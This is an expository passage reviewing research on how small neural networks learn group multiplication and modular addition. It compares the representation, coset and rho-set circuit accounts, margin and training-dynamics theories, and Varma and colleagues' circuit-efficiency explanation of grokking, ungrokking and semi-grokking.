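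Chughtai and colleagues report that one of their expectations failed. They thought the size of a representation's matrices would measure its complexity, and so expected networks trained on S5 to use representations of at most four dimensions. Over 50 seeds, networks most often learned the sign and the standard representation, but they also commonly learned five-dimensional ones. None learned the six-dimensional one. The number of representations each network learned also varied, and was most often two. The sign consistently came first, but the rest did not always follow in order of size.

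Another surprise was that the networks learned the standard representation more often than the standard-sign. The right answer scores 4 with either character, but the best wrong answers score 2 with the standard and only 1 with the standard-sign. Chughtai and colleagues note that the standard-sign performs better for a given total weight.

### Circuits built on cosets

In December 2023, Stander, Yu and colleagues reported a different algorithm in the same kind of network (*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, 2024). They trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the group of rearrangements of six objects.

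Their account uses subgroups, which are smaller groups inside a group. The 24 elements of S5 that leave the object in position 5 where it is form a subgroup. Combining every element of a subgroup with one fixed element gives a coset, such as the 24 elements that move the object in position 5 to position 1. Stander and colleagues compared each neuron with every subgroup of the group (S5 has 156). For most neurons, the input was almost exactly constant on each coset of one of these subgroups.

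One of their examples is a neuron that helps to determine whether ab moves an object from position 5 to position 1. Since b acts first, it moves the object from position 5 to some position j. The element a then moves whatever is in some position i to position 1. So ab moves the object from 5 to 1 exactly when i = j. The neuron receives one number that depends on i and another that depends on j:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
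|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input from a, if i is this position | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Input from b, if j is this position | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If b moves the object from 5 to 2 and a moves it from 2 to 1, the inputs are 2 and −2. They cancel, so the neuron is inactive. If a instead moves the object in position 4 to position 1, both inputs are −2. The total of −4 means that ab doesn't move the object from 5 to 1, but ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the neuron is still inactive. A partner neuron with all the signs reversed would output 4. Together, the two neurons are inactive only when i = j.

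When either neuron is active, its output weights lower the scores of the 24 candidates that move position 5 to position 1. The network can have similar neurons for all 25 pairs of starting and finishing positions, in which case the right answer is the only candidate whose score is not lowered.

This circuit never multiplies matrices, but it would still produce much of the evidence that Chughtai and colleagues found. The 25 yes-or-no facts about where ab moves each object are the entries of ab's permutation matrix, so anyone who looks for ρ(ab) in the activations should find it. The scores will also resemble characters, because Stander and colleagues argue that the network in effect counts the cosets that contain both ab and c. In this example, that count is the number of positions from which ab and c move an object to the same place, which equals the standard character of abc⁻¹ plus one.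 A forecast that the scores will look like sums of characters can therefore be correct even if the network doesn't use the algorithm that led to the forecast.

Stander and colleagues searched for the lookup table of matrices and for the matrix multiplication, but found them only for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. Chughtai and colleagues had earlier plotted the input weights of their main network and found that the group elements clustered by cosets of a 12-element subgroup. They noted this in an appendix and said it was hard to tell whether it meant anything.

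To test their account, Stander and colleagues removed every neuron that didn't fit it. Accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 S5 networks and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two. They also altered the networks to test whether each neuron detects when its two inputs cancel. Reversing the sign of the inputs from a alone cut accuracy to zero, while reversing both sets did no harm. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which makes a neuron active for negative totals as well as positive ones, reduced the error by a factor of more than a million. They argue that there is no reason to expect this last result if the networks use the matrix algorithm.

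### Testing explanations with proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, show that these interventions can't establish the coset account. They repeated them on networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the identity and the whole group, so it has no useful cosets. The results still followed the same pattern. Reversing one set of inputs cut accuracy to zero, reversing both left it at 99.7%, and taking the absolute value lowered the error. Stander and colleagues' predictions were correct, but they also hold for networks that can't be using their algorithm.

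Wu and colleagues accept both earlier papers' observations that each neuron uses one representation and that its inputs are constant on cosets, but they argue that neither paper explains how the neurons work together. In the worked example, for instance, any five different numbers could replace 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and the inputs would still cancel in the right cases. The coset account therefore allows two of the numbers to be nearly equal, in which case the neuron would barely respond to some wrong answers.

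The missing structure is what Wu and colleagues call a ρ-set, a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation only rearrange among themselves. For the standard representation of S5, the smallest useful set has five vectors, one for each position. In networks trained on S4, the vectors they extracted from the weights formed the corners of a tetrahedron. Each neuron belongs to a pair of vectors, which gives 25 pairs for S5, and all the pairs share the same list of numbers. Whatever a and b are, the 25 neurons then produce the same 25 activations in a different arrangement. The right answer therefore has the same lead for every input pair. (Partner neurons with reversed signs are unnecessary, because every wrong answer receives a penalty from at least one of the 25.)

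This structure may also explain why characters fitted the scores so unevenly. With the list 4, 2, 0, −2, −4, some candidates that differ from the right answer by one swap lose 2 points and others lose 8, although all have the same character value. In a calculation for this list, the standard character accounts for about 53% of the variance in the circuit's scores, which is closer to the networks at 39% to 60% than to the one at 84.8%.

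Instead of relying on interventions, Wu and colleagues ask how good a guarantee of accuracy each explanation can support. Their method has four steps.

1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate a minimum for the right answer's lead in the idealized network.
3. Calculate a limit on how much the difference between the two networks' weights could reduce that lead.
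4. Count the input pairs for which the lead is larger than the limit. The real network must get all of these right.

Testing the network on every input pair would give its exact accuracy without needing an explanation. A good explanation should let us guarantee an accuracy almost as high in less time. The ρ-set explanation saves time because the correct answer in its idealized network leads by the same margin on every pair, so we can calculate that margin from a single pair.

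Wu and colleagues applied this method to 100 networks trained on S5. Trying every input pair took 2.20 seconds on average and confirmed an average accuracy of 100%. Using the ρ-set explanation took 0.75 seconds and gave an average lower bound of 50.4% on accuracy. With the coset explanation, the lower bound was 0% for every network.

The 50.4% average combines two very different groups of networks. For 45% of the networks, the ρ-set explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, and for about half it guaranteed nothing. Many of the failures could be traced to neurons that didn't all share the same list of numbers, or to missing pairs among the 25. Among the 55% of networks with neither problem, the average guarantee was 91.7%. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks.

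A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, because it requires the real weights, and not just the outputs, to be close to the idealized ones. A low guarantee is much weaker evidence against an explanation. To turn the coset account into a calculation, Wu and colleagues had to make choices that Stander and colleagues had left open, and they concede that some of these may have been too pessimistic. They built no such calculation for the matrix algorithm, which doesn't specify how the ReLU neurons do the multiplication.

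The ρ-sets may also explain why networks prefer the standard representation to the standard-sign. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the standard-sign, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the standard-sign. Wu and colleagues report that ranking representations by the size of their smallest ρ-set reproduces the order of the frequencies that Chughtai and colleagues had published, while ranking them by dimension does not. This is an accommodation, since the frequencies were already public. It looks use-novel, though, because Wu and colleagues identified the ρ-sets from the weights and took their sizes from group theory.

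They also credit their co-author Jacob Drori with predicting that the vectors would form a ρ-set. This was a forecast only in a limited sense, because he based it on a partly finished analysis of trained networks rather than on a theory of training.

### The margin theorem for groups

In November 2023, a month before the coset account appeared, Morwani and colleagues extended their margin theorem from modular addition to other groups. They used the same proof and the same kind of quadratic network, but replaced frequencies with irreducible representations, all of which must be real. The network needs at least 2Σd³ neurons, where d is the dimension of a representation and the sum runs over the non-trivial representations. For S5, this minimum is 1,190. The theorem also requires the sum of d^1.5 χ(g) over the same representations, where χ is the character of each, to be negative for every element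 g except the identity. S3, S4 and S5 meet this condition.

Every network with the maximum margin then has two properties. Each neuron's weights are combinations of the matrix entries of a single non-trivial representation, and every non-trivial representation appears in at least one neuron. For a group of n elements, the maximum margin is

2/(3√(3n)) × 1/Σd^2.5,

where the sum again covers the non-trivial representations. Morwani and colleagues trained quadratic networks on S3, S4 and S5. On S5, the margin approached this value, and each neuron settled on one representation. For groups that fail the condition on characters, they say that each neuron still uses one representation but that only some of the representations appear.

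Morwani and colleagues describe the theorem as aligning closely with what Chughtai and colleagues had observed nine months earlier. It does for single neurons, and the later dispute doesn't affect this, since Wu and colleagues also found one representation per neuron in all the networks they examined. The theorem is much less accurate about which representations appear. It requires all six non-trivial representations of S5, whereas the ReLU networks usually learned two and never learned the six-dimensional one. The theorem doesn't cover those networks, and with 128 neurons they were far narrower than it requires, but they were the networks whose behavior Morwani and colleagues wanted to explain.

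The theorem is weak evidence about which algorithm the network learns. Morwani and colleagues summarize the earlier finding as a network that multiplies matrices, but their proof is about the weights of each neuron, and those weights would also suit a circuit made of ρ-sets. Their quadratic activation makes the comparison harder, because squaring yields products, so a quadratic network could multiply matrices directly even if ReLU networks do something else. The theorem's agreement with the earlier finding therefore supports a claim about features but doesn't help decide between the matrix and coset algorithms.

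The theorem bears on how neurons combine because the maximum margin requires an equal margin across input pairs. Wu and colleagues suggest that so many of their networks use one shared list of numbers because this equalizes the margin. Networks without a shared list tended to have larger weights and higher error, which fits the suggestion, but they made it only after finding the pattern.

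## Training dynamics and the order in which features appear

Theories of training dynamics describe how the weights change during training, so unlike margin theory they can also cover which feature a network learns first and how long that takes.

This work builds on a 2013 analysis of deep linear networks by Andrew Saxe and colleagues. Such a network has several layers of weights but no activation function, so it can only compute weighted sums of its inputs. It still learns in steps, because the weights in each layer grow at a rate that depends on the weights in the others. The relationship between inputs and outputs in the training data can be split into separate patterns, each with its own strength (a singular value). Saxe and colleagues showed that, from suitable starting weights, the network learns these patterns one after another, strongest first. For the simplest case with very small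 starting weights, *Alternating Gradient Flows* gives a time of appearance inversely proportional to the pattern's strength, so a pattern half as strong takes twice as long. Researchers can therefore measure the strengths before training and use them to forecast the order and relative timing.

### An early theory for arithmetic

Liu and colleagues tried something similar in 2022 for their toy network, which adds two learned vectors and decodes the sum. They got their 40% threshold by counting equations, but that count doesn't predict how fast the network learns. To predict the speed, they replaced the real training error with a simpler quantity, the effective loss. This is the average squared distance between the summed vectors of any two training pairs with the same answer, such as 2 + 5 and 3 + 4. They assumed that training moves the vectors downhill on this average, and ignored the decoder.

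The resulting equations are linear and have an exact solution. Any arrangement of the vectors is a mix of independent components, and all but two shrink exponentially, each at its own rate. Those two never shrink, because they only shift or stretch the evenly spaced line that the vectors move toward. The slowest of the others, with rate λ₃, determines how long the line takes to form. When the network trains on less than about 40% of the pairs, λ₃ is usually zero and the line never forms. Above that, λ₃ rises with the amount of data, so the network should generalize sooner.

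In the example Liu and colleagues plotted, the vectors settled into a line after about three times the calculated timescale. The calculated speeds matched the real ones only in their general trend, and Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because the calculation leaves out the decoder. The formula for the rate was new, but it depends on a guess about how training changes the vectors.

### Dormant and active neurons

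*Alternating Gradient Flows* (AGF), from June 2025, starts from the real training error instead. It covers networks with one hidden layer, trained on squared error from very small starting weights. At first, every neuron is dormant, with weights too small to affect the output. A neuron becomes active once its weights are large enough to do so.

Subtracting the active neurons' output from the correct output leaves the residual, r(x), which is the part of the task that the network hasn't learned yet. A dormant neuron with weights θ and output f(x; θ) has the utility

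U(θ) = average over all inputs x of ⟨f(x; θ), r(x)⟩,

where the brackets mean multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up. Utility is high if the neuron's output resembles what is missing.

Training changes both the direction of a neuron's weights (their proportions to one another) and their overall size. While the weights are tiny, their direction changes much faster than their size. A dormant neuron's weights therefore turn towards a direction with high utility long before the neuron affects the output. The residual stays almost fixed during this time, so dormant neurons don't influence one another.

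In the modular-addition network, a neuron's output is a product of three weights, and the neuron's size grows at a rate proportional to its utility times the square of its current size. Suppose a neuron starts at size 0.001, keeps a constant utility, and becomes active at size 1. Its size is only 0.002 halfway through the time it takes to become active, 0.01 after 90% of that time, and 0.09 after 99%. This is why the error stays nearly flat for a long time and then drops suddenly.

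AGF turns this into a procedure:

1. Let each dormant neuron turn towards higher utility, and keep a running total of the utility it has had.
2. Activate the first neuron whose total reaches a threshold, which is higher for neurons that started smaller.
3. Let all the active neurons adjust together until they can't reduce the error any further.
4. Calculate the new residual and go back to step 1.

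Each round produces one flat stretch and one drop in the error. The procedure approximates gradient descent with very small steps. For one simple kind of linear network, the paper proves that the procedure matches this form of gradient descent in the limit as the starting weights shrink to zero, but leaves the general case open.

### Frequencies 1, 3 and 5

For modular addition, *Alternating Gradient Flows* changes how the network receives its inputs. Each number a is represented by a template, a list of p numbers, shifted a places around a circle. The network must output the template shifted by a + b places. Any template is a sum of waves, so choosing the template sets the strength of each frequency in the data. In the main example, p is 20 and the template contains frequencies 1, 3 and 5, with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network has 18 neurons that square their inputs, and it trains on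 every pair.

A neuron's utility turns out to be a sum over frequencies. Each term multiplies the strengths of that frequency in the neuron's three lists of weights by the cube of its strength in the template. As in the margin proof, it pays to put all the weight on one frequency. The highest utility available from a frequency of strength s is √(2/(27p³)) × s³, so halving the strength divides the utility by eight. The formulas give the following forecast:

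| Frequency | Strength in the template | Highest utility (relative) | Share of the initial error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 64 | 76% |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 19% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 5% |

The theory also covers the phases. Within each neuron, the phases of the two input waves must add up to the phase of the output wave plus the template's phase. Squaring also produces unwanted waves, so neurons that share a frequency must have phases spread out so that these waves cancel. Gromov's construction used many neurons with random phases to cancel them. With well-chosen phases, six neurons per frequency are enough, so 18 are enough for three frequencies.

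The trained network learned frequencies 1, 3 and 5 in that order, in separate steps. Its neurons formed groups with one frequency each, and the phases within a group were spread out. The curves from gradient descent stayed close to those from the AGF procedure, but the evidence for this is a plot of one run, and the AGF curves come from a simulation that began with the network's starting weights. Without a simulation, the theory gives only a minimum wait for each frequency.

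One of the paper's theorems, that the strongest frequency gives the only local maximum of utility, seems too strong. It would mean that nearly every neuron turns towards frequency 1 at first. But if a neuron has all its weight on frequency 3, with a utility set at 125 (5 cubed), moving 1% of its squared weight to frequency 1 lowers its utility to 0.99^1.5 × 125 + 0.01^1.5 × 1,000, or about 124.1. Training therefore wouldn't move the neuron off frequency 3.

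The forecast order usually still holds after this correction, because neurons on frequency 1 still grow fastest. But the starting weights matter more than the theorem implies. The time a neuron takes to become active is roughly inversely proportional to the product of its utility and starting size, so a neuron on frequency 3 could become active first if it started more than eight times as large as one on frequency 1. With strengths of 10 and 9 instead of 10 and 5, a starting size about 1.4 times as large would be enough.

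### What was already known

The Fourier features, the single frequency per neuron and the phase condition were all public by January 2023, so *Alternating Gradient Flows* explains them after the fact. The order in which the frequencies appear, the size of each drop in the loss and the timing were new. The paper claims to give the first theoretical account of that order. Earlier experiments couldn't have revealed a rule based on differences in the frequencies' strengths, because their inputs contained every frequency equally.

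The theory and the experiment appeared together, so it is unclear which came first. This matters little, because anyone can pick a new template and write down the predicted order before training a network. If a network with small starting weights of similar size repeatedly learned a much weaker frequency first, that would refute the claim.

Still, the order alone isn't very surprising, because the 2013 work on linear networks had already found that stronger patterns come first, and a theorist might have guessed the same here without new mathematics. The cubic dependence on strength is more distinctive, and measuring waiting times over many templates would test it much better than the order does.

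### When every frequency is equally strong

Most work on modular addition represents each number by a list with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else (a one-hot input). As a template, this list contains every frequency at the same strength. All the utilities are therefore equal, and the rule that the strongest frequency comes first can't be used to predict which is learned first.

The theory still favors single frequencies. For one-hot inputs, its formula for a dormant neuron's utility matches the formula for the neuron's average class-weighted margin in the proof by Morwani and colleagues, apart from a factor of (p − 1)/p. This theory of early training therefore reaches the same features as their theory of the endpoint, through nearly the same algebra. It may also explain why Gromov found Fourier features with squared error and no weight decay, if his starting weights were small enough for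 it to apply.

With the strengths tied, the starting weights must determine which frequency each neuron learns. He and colleagues worked out how this happens in a network that applies the same input weights to both numbers. The correct phase for the output wave is then twice the phase of the input wave, and the misalignment D is the difference between the output wave's actual phase and the correct one. Each frequency in a neuron grows at a rate proportional to cos D, while the speed at which its phases shift depends on sin D. The phases of a badly aligned frequency therefore have to shift before it can grow quickly. Larger waves also grow faster, which widens small early differences in size.

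Someone who has the random starting weights could therefore forecast the final frequency of every neuron before training begins. He et al. illustrate the rule with one neuron in which the frequency that came to dominate had started out relatively large and well aligned. They also varied the starting size and misalignment of a frequency and found the expected trend after 10,000 steps. A stricter test would predict the final frequency of every neuron in a wide network and count how many predictions were right.

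With one-hot inputs and squared error, the AGF procedure can't remove the whole residual until it has learned every frequency. In a wide enough network, it therefore gives the same "all frequencies" result as the margin theorem, and neither explains why Nanda and colleagues' transformer uses only five.

A network can also learn some training examples before others, not just some frequencies before others. The main analyses above avoid this question by training on every pair. When He and colleagues held back a quarter of the pairs for p = 23 and watched the network train, they saw that it first learned the training pairs that appeared in both orders, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3. Its accuracy on training pairs that appeared in only one order fell to zero, and it memorized those later.

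### Other groups and longer sequences

Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, extended AGF from modular addition to any finite group, and from two elements to sequences of k elements. Irreducible representations take the place of frequencies. For a representation with real n × n matrices and strength s in the template, the score that determines the order is

s^(k+1) / n^((k−1)/2).

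For representations that need complex numbers, 2n replaces n. The network should learn the representation with the highest score first.

With one-hot inputs, all the strengths are equal, so the network should learn representations with smaller matrices first. For S3, the two-dimensional representation's score is 71% of the sign representation's (n = 1) when there are two elements to combine, and 25% when there are five. The network should therefore always learn the sign representation first, and the sign representation's lead should grow with sequence length. Marchetti and colleagues trained networks on sequences of two to five elements and report that the time between the two learning steps grew with length. However, they also used larger starting weights for longer sequences and a different learning rate for the shortest, so length wasn't the only thing that changed.

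They connect this to the hypothesis of Chughtai and colleagues that networks learn representations in order of size, and argue that the effect is real but too small to see easily with two elements. The published results on S5 support this only in part. The sign scores twice as much as the four-dimensional representations, and it did consistently come first. The four-, five- and six-dimensional ones score 0.50, 0.45 and 0.41, which is close enough for an irregular order to be unsurprising. But the standard and standard-sign representations both have four dimensions and tie exactly, while the networks clearly preferred the standard. Wu and colleagues' count of vectors gives a reason for that preference, and the dynamical score doesn't. (The networks on S5 used ReLU neurons and only 40% of the pairs, so they were outside the theory's scope, and the proof also assumes that no two scores tie.)

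For their clearest demonstrations of step-by-step learning, Marchetti and colleagues chose templates that would make the steps visible. They spaced the representations' strengths well apart and usually made the smaller representations much stronger, because networks tend to learn representations of similar strength together and may never learn very weak ones. These runs confirm the order under favorable conditions, but they don't show how often ordinary data would produce a clear one.

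The theory also gives a width sufficient for perfect learning. For adding k numbers modulo p, it is (k + 1) × 2^(k−1) × p/2 neurons, with p/2 rounded down. When p = 22, that is 66 neurons for two numbers and 2,464 for six. In 2,205 training runs, the results were consistent with this scaling. Some networks too narrow for an exact solution still performed well by finding partial solutions.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* separately proves that, for any finite group, random starting weights lead each neuron to a single irreducible representation. The neuron's matrices also end up with rank one, so two vectors are enough to specify each matrix. According to Marchetti and colleagues, whose own solutions have the same property, this is essentially the ρ-set structure that Wu and colleagues had found in trained networks. If so, theories of training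 can now derive much of that structure, though they did so only after it had been found. Rank one alone doesn't explain why networks trained on S5 would use a set of only five vectors.

### ReLU networks and transformers

Most of these proofs require polynomial activations, such as squaring. He et al. tested how much this matters by training a network with ReLU neurons and then swapping in other activations without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with squaring or the absolute value and fell to about 4% with a linear function. They explain that ReLU is half its input plus half the absolute value of its input, and the linear halves cancel across neurons with evenly spread phases. This supports using squaring as a model of the finished ReLU network, but is weaker evidence that the two networks learn in the same way.

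Marchetti and colleagues compared how networks with different activations learn on cyclic groups. ReLU networks learned the frequencies in a similar order to polynomial ones. For smooth activations, the researchers expect the theory to work if the activation behaves near zero like a polynomial with a term of degree k, where k is the number of inputs. The results fit this condition. With two inputs, GeLU (a smooth relative of ReLU) has the necessary squared term and followed the theory, while tanh, an S-shaped function, lacks it and seemed to learn several frequencies at once. With three inputs, the results were reversed, since tanh has a cubed term and GeLU doesn't. The researchers don't count the exceptions as failed predictions, which is fair as long as they set the condition before seeing the results. ReLU has a sharp corner at zero and can't be approximated there by such a polynomial,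 so the condition doesn't explain why its learning order was similar to that of polynomial networks.

Larger starting weights make the steps in the loss curve less distinct, even in networks that the theory covers. *Alternating Gradient Flows* acknowledges that ordinary loss curves often have no visible steps, and suggests that a smooth curve may contain many small ones. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, since neither a stepped curve nor a smooth one would then count against it.

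For transformers, the theory has worked only in a simplified case. *Alternating Gradient Flows* analyzes a transformer with no nonlinearity other than attention, which learns to fit linear relationships from examples in its input. Attention heads take the place of neurons, and each turns towards the direction in which the inputs vary most among those that no active head has learned. The minimum time before a head learns a direction is inversely proportional to the square of the variance along it. The simulated AGF steps match training well, but Yedi Zhang and colleagues had already described this sequence.

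Marchetti and colleagues also observed recurrent networks learning representations one at a time. They constructed efficient solutions for recurrent and deeper networks but did not prove that training finds them. A transformer could combine group elements in sequence, in pairs arranged as a tree, or by an algebraic shortcut that needs fewer layers, and they leave open when training would favor each algorithm.

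## Circuit efficiency and the reversal of grokking

Most theories of training dynamics cover networks trained on every input pair, so there are no unseen pairs and no grokking to explain. In September 2023, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a theory for the case where some pairs are missing from training. It forecasts which of two algorithms will prevail, one that memorizes or one that generalizes, but it assumes that the network can run both rather than deriving either one.

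### Two circuits competing for weight

A memorizing circuit stores the answers to the training examples and gives wrong answers on other inputs, while a generalizing circuit follows a rule that works on every input. In the theory, each circuit has its own weights, and the network adds their scores. A circuit's efficiency is how large a score it produces for a given total weight size.

Because of weight decay, a network that has memorized its training data can still improve by shifting weight to a more efficient circuit. According to Varma and colleagues, grokking needs three ingredients:

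1. The generalizing circuit works on unseen inputs, and the memorizing circuit doesn't.
2. The generalizing circuit is more efficient.
3. The generalizing circuit is slower to learn.

Nanda and colleagues had already sketched a similar explanation in an appendix, and Xander Davies and colleagues had listed much the same ingredients in March 2023. Varma and colleagues mainly added a definition of efficiency based on weight size, which made the explanation testable.

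Varma and colleagues first built a simulation in which both circuits are fixed lookup tables and training adjusts only how strongly each contributes. Each strength is the product of two numbers, and one of these starts much smaller for the generalizing table (0.005 against 1), so that table grows slowly. The simulated network groks. If the generalizing table needs more weight than the memorizing one, the network never generalizes, and if both tables start equal, it generalizes without a delay. The simulation shows that the three ingredients are enough for grokking, but not that real networks have them, since they were put in by hand.

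The third ingredient, the slower learning of the generalizing circuit, is the least explained. Varma and colleagues borrow a suggestion from Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris that a generalizing circuit has several parts, each of little use until the others work, whereas a memorizing circuit can store one example at a time, and each stored example is useful immediately. The delay resembles the slow start of neurons whose output is a product of several small weights, but they don't derive it from the network's equations.

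### The critical dataset size

If a circuit already gets a new training example right, it doesn't need to change, so its efficiency stays the same. If it gets the example wrong, it has to store another answer, which takes more weight. A generalizing circuit should therefore need the same amount of weight however many examples there are, while a memorizing circuit should need more with nearly every addition.

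Varma and colleagues also assume that memorizing requires a smaller parameter norm than generalizing when there are only a few examples. The two norms must then be equal at some dataset size, which they call the critical dataset size, unless the task has too few possible inputs to reach it. Weight decay favors generalizing above this size and memorizing below it.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a generalizing circuit needs weights of total size 30 to produce a score of a given strength, and a memorizing circuit needs 0.02 per training example to produce the same score. The two circuits need weights of equal total size at 30/0.02 = 1,500 examples.

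What happens near the crossing depends on how scores grow with weights. Suppose that multiplying a circuit's weights by c multiplies its scores by c^κ. The penalty for producing a score w is then proportional to w^(2/κ). When κ is above 2, each extra unit of score costs less than the one before, so the cheapest arrangement gets everything from the more efficient circuit. When κ is below 2, each extra unit costs more than the one before, and the cheapest arrangement uses both. Varma and colleagues prove that the circuits' scores are then proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)), where P is the weight size each circuit needs for the standard score. With κ = 1.2, the value in their simulation, the exponent is −3, and the invented numbers give:

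| Training examples | Memorizing cost | Generalizing cost | Generalizing circuit's share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 30 | 4% |
| 1,200 | 24 | 30 | 34% |
| 1,500 | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| 1,800 | 36 | 30 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 60 | 30 | 89% |

On an unseen pair, the generalizing circuit raises the score of the right answer and the memorizing circuit raises the score of a wrong one. The network gets the pair right only if the generalizing share is above half, so accuracy changes abruptly at 1,500 examples even though the shares change gradually. Doubling the strength of weight decay makes both circuits smaller but leaves the crossing at 1,500 examples, because that strength doesn't appear in the formula.

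Varma and colleagues derived four predictions from this theory and tested them on one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113.

### Do the costs behave as predicted?

To measure each circuit's efficiency, the researchers needed networks that contained only one of them. They got pure memorizers by training on random labels, which have no rule to learn, and pure generalizers by training on large datasets and keeping only the networks in which more than 95% of the size of the output scores came from Fourier waves. They varied the dataset size, the weight decay and the random seed, and recorded the total weight size and the score of the right answer.

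As predicted, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach a given score as the dataset grew, and the generalizing networks didn't. Results varied a lot between seeds, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than the generalizing ones.

This prediction held, but it wasn't very risky, because storing more random answers should take more weight on almost any theory. The result for generalizing networks has a selection problem, because only networks already following the Fourier algorithm counted. An algorithm that covers every pair probably wouldn't need more weight when more of those pairs are in the training set. The random labels may also overstate how much weight it takes to memorize real sums. A network can store 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 as one fact, but not if the two have unrelated labels.

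### Ungrokking

The second prediction is ungrokking, the reversal of grokking. Varma and colleagues trained a network on all 12,769 pairs until it had learned the general rule, then continued training it on a small subset. The theory implies that if the subset is smaller than the critical size, weight decay will gradually replace the general rule with memorized answers, even though the network already answered every pair in the subset correctly.

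For modular addition, Varma and colleagues tried seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494 pairs (3% to 12% of the total), with ten seeds each. The networks did revert on the smallest subsets, where accuracy outside the training data fell to nearly zero while accuracy on the training data stayed perfect. Across subset sizes, final accuracy showed the sharp transition that the theory predicts.

This is a good forecast by the standards of the field. Networks are known to forget old examples when they are trained on new ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting, but this network was only retrained on some of its original examples. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2024), Varma pointed out that this result is unexpected under some other explanations of grokking. If grokking is just the moment when a network finds the right representation of the numbers, there is no reason to expect the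 network to lose that representation later.

However, the theory doesn't give a value for the critical dataset size, as Varma confirmed in the interview. Liu and colleagues' theory did give one, 40% of all pairs, but only for a toy network. Researchers could use the measurements of each circuit's weight to find the dataset size at which both circuits need the same weight for the same score, then check whether networks stop generalizing at that size. As a related test, Varma suggested using the measured efficiencies to predict the gap between training and test performance at any dataset size.

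Because the first stage used every pair, the network had already trained on the "unseen" pairs of the second stage. The experiment therefore tests whether the network keeps a general rule after most of the examples are removed.

### Different strengths of weight decay

The third prediction is that the final accuracy after ungrokking doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as there is some. Weight decay drives the process, but the theory holds that its strength affects the speed of the change and not which circuit is more efficient. Stronger weight decay therefore shouldn't let a network generalize from fewer examples.

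Varma and colleagues repeated the ungrokking experiment with a range of weight decay strengths, and the curves of accuracy against subset size almost coincided. This is probably their best result, because the prediction is specific and goes against a reasonable guess, and a shift in the curves would have counted against the theory.

They ran the same experiment on nine further tasks from modular arithmetic and the composition of permutations. In many cases accuracy fell below 100%, often to nearly zero, and for most of the tasks the transition didn't depend on weight decay. The paper doesn't explain the exceptions. Each run lasted 100,000 steps on the smaller dataset, so accuracy may still have been changing when some of them ended.

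The theory adds a penalty to the error, but the networks used AdamW, a training method that shrinks the weights directly at each step. The two aren't quite equivalent, which makes the agreement between theory and experiment slightly more surprising.

### Semi-grokking

Near the critical size, the theory allows a network to end up with either one circuit or a mixture that gets only some unseen pairs right. Varma and colleagues call a delayed rise to middling accuracy semi-grokking. They acknowledge that the theory doesn't strictly imply semi-grokking, since it doesn't determine whether κ is above or below 2.

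A naive calculation suggests that semi-grokking shouldn't happen. A signal that passes through the neurons of a one-layer transformer is multiplied by at least four sets of weights in a row (embedding, into the neurons, out of the neurons, and output), so doubling all the weights would multiply that part of the output by at least 16. That corresponds to κ = 4 or more, at which the network would use only one circuit. The count is rough because transformers also have paths that skip some of these weights.

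In the simplest version of the theory, accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% at the crossing, even with a mixture. Varma said in the interview that real networks pass through intermediate accuracies because the generalizing circuit is more confident on some inputs than on others.

Semi-grokking was difficult to produce because networks need much longer to generalize from small datasets and the critical size varies with the seed. Varma and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the typical critical size, hoping that some seeds would produce evenly matched circuits. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly showed semi-grokking at the end of training. In one example, accuracy on unseen pairs settled at 83%.

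But it isn't clear that the semi-grokking runs had finished. One network trained on 1,532 pairs reached about 55% accuracy after 8 million epochs, stayed there for 10 million more, and then rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues guess that many of the other runs would also have generalized fully with more time. They suggest that a network may move through several generalizing circuits, each more efficient and slower to learn than the last. If so, a plateau at middling accuracy could be a temporary stage rather than the balance between two circuits that the theory describes.

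The fourth prediction therefore deserves the lowest grade. The phenomenon was new, and the researchers used the theory to decide where to look for it, but finding nothing would not have refuted the theory.

The semi-grokking runs also exposed a problem with the critical size. Networks trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs, while networks that started with the general rule and then lost part of it ended at about 70% with only 800 to 1,000 pairs. If efficiency alone decided the outcome, the starting point wouldn't matter. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds. In their ungrokking runs, networks that began with the general rule reached a lower training loss than networks that began with random weights, so training from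 scratch doesn't reliably find the solution with the lowest loss.

### A contest between given circuits

All four predictions are about which of two circuits prevails. None of them identifies the generalizing circuit, which Nanda and colleagues had already described. Varma and colleagues used that description to measure how much each circuit contributes, and they say that watching these measurements during training helped them form the theory. The measurements need it, because without the list of Fourier waves there would be no way to separate the two circuits' scores. (They don't know how the memorizing circuit works, so they count whatever the Fourier waves leave unexplained as memorization.)

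The main ungrokking test doesn't need any of this, but it measures only accuracy, so it can't identify the algorithm. To choose between the Clock and the Pizza, for example, someone would have to write down both circuits and calculate the weight norm each requires, which would again take margin theory or something like it.

Real circuits aren't separate in the way the theory assumes, either. Varma called that assumption "completely unrealistic" in the interview and said that a network's memorizing and generalizing stages use many of the same weights, far more than chance would produce. He thinks of the circuits as cannibalizing each other. The predictions still did well, perhaps because they depend only on how the two circuits' efficiencies change with dataset size.

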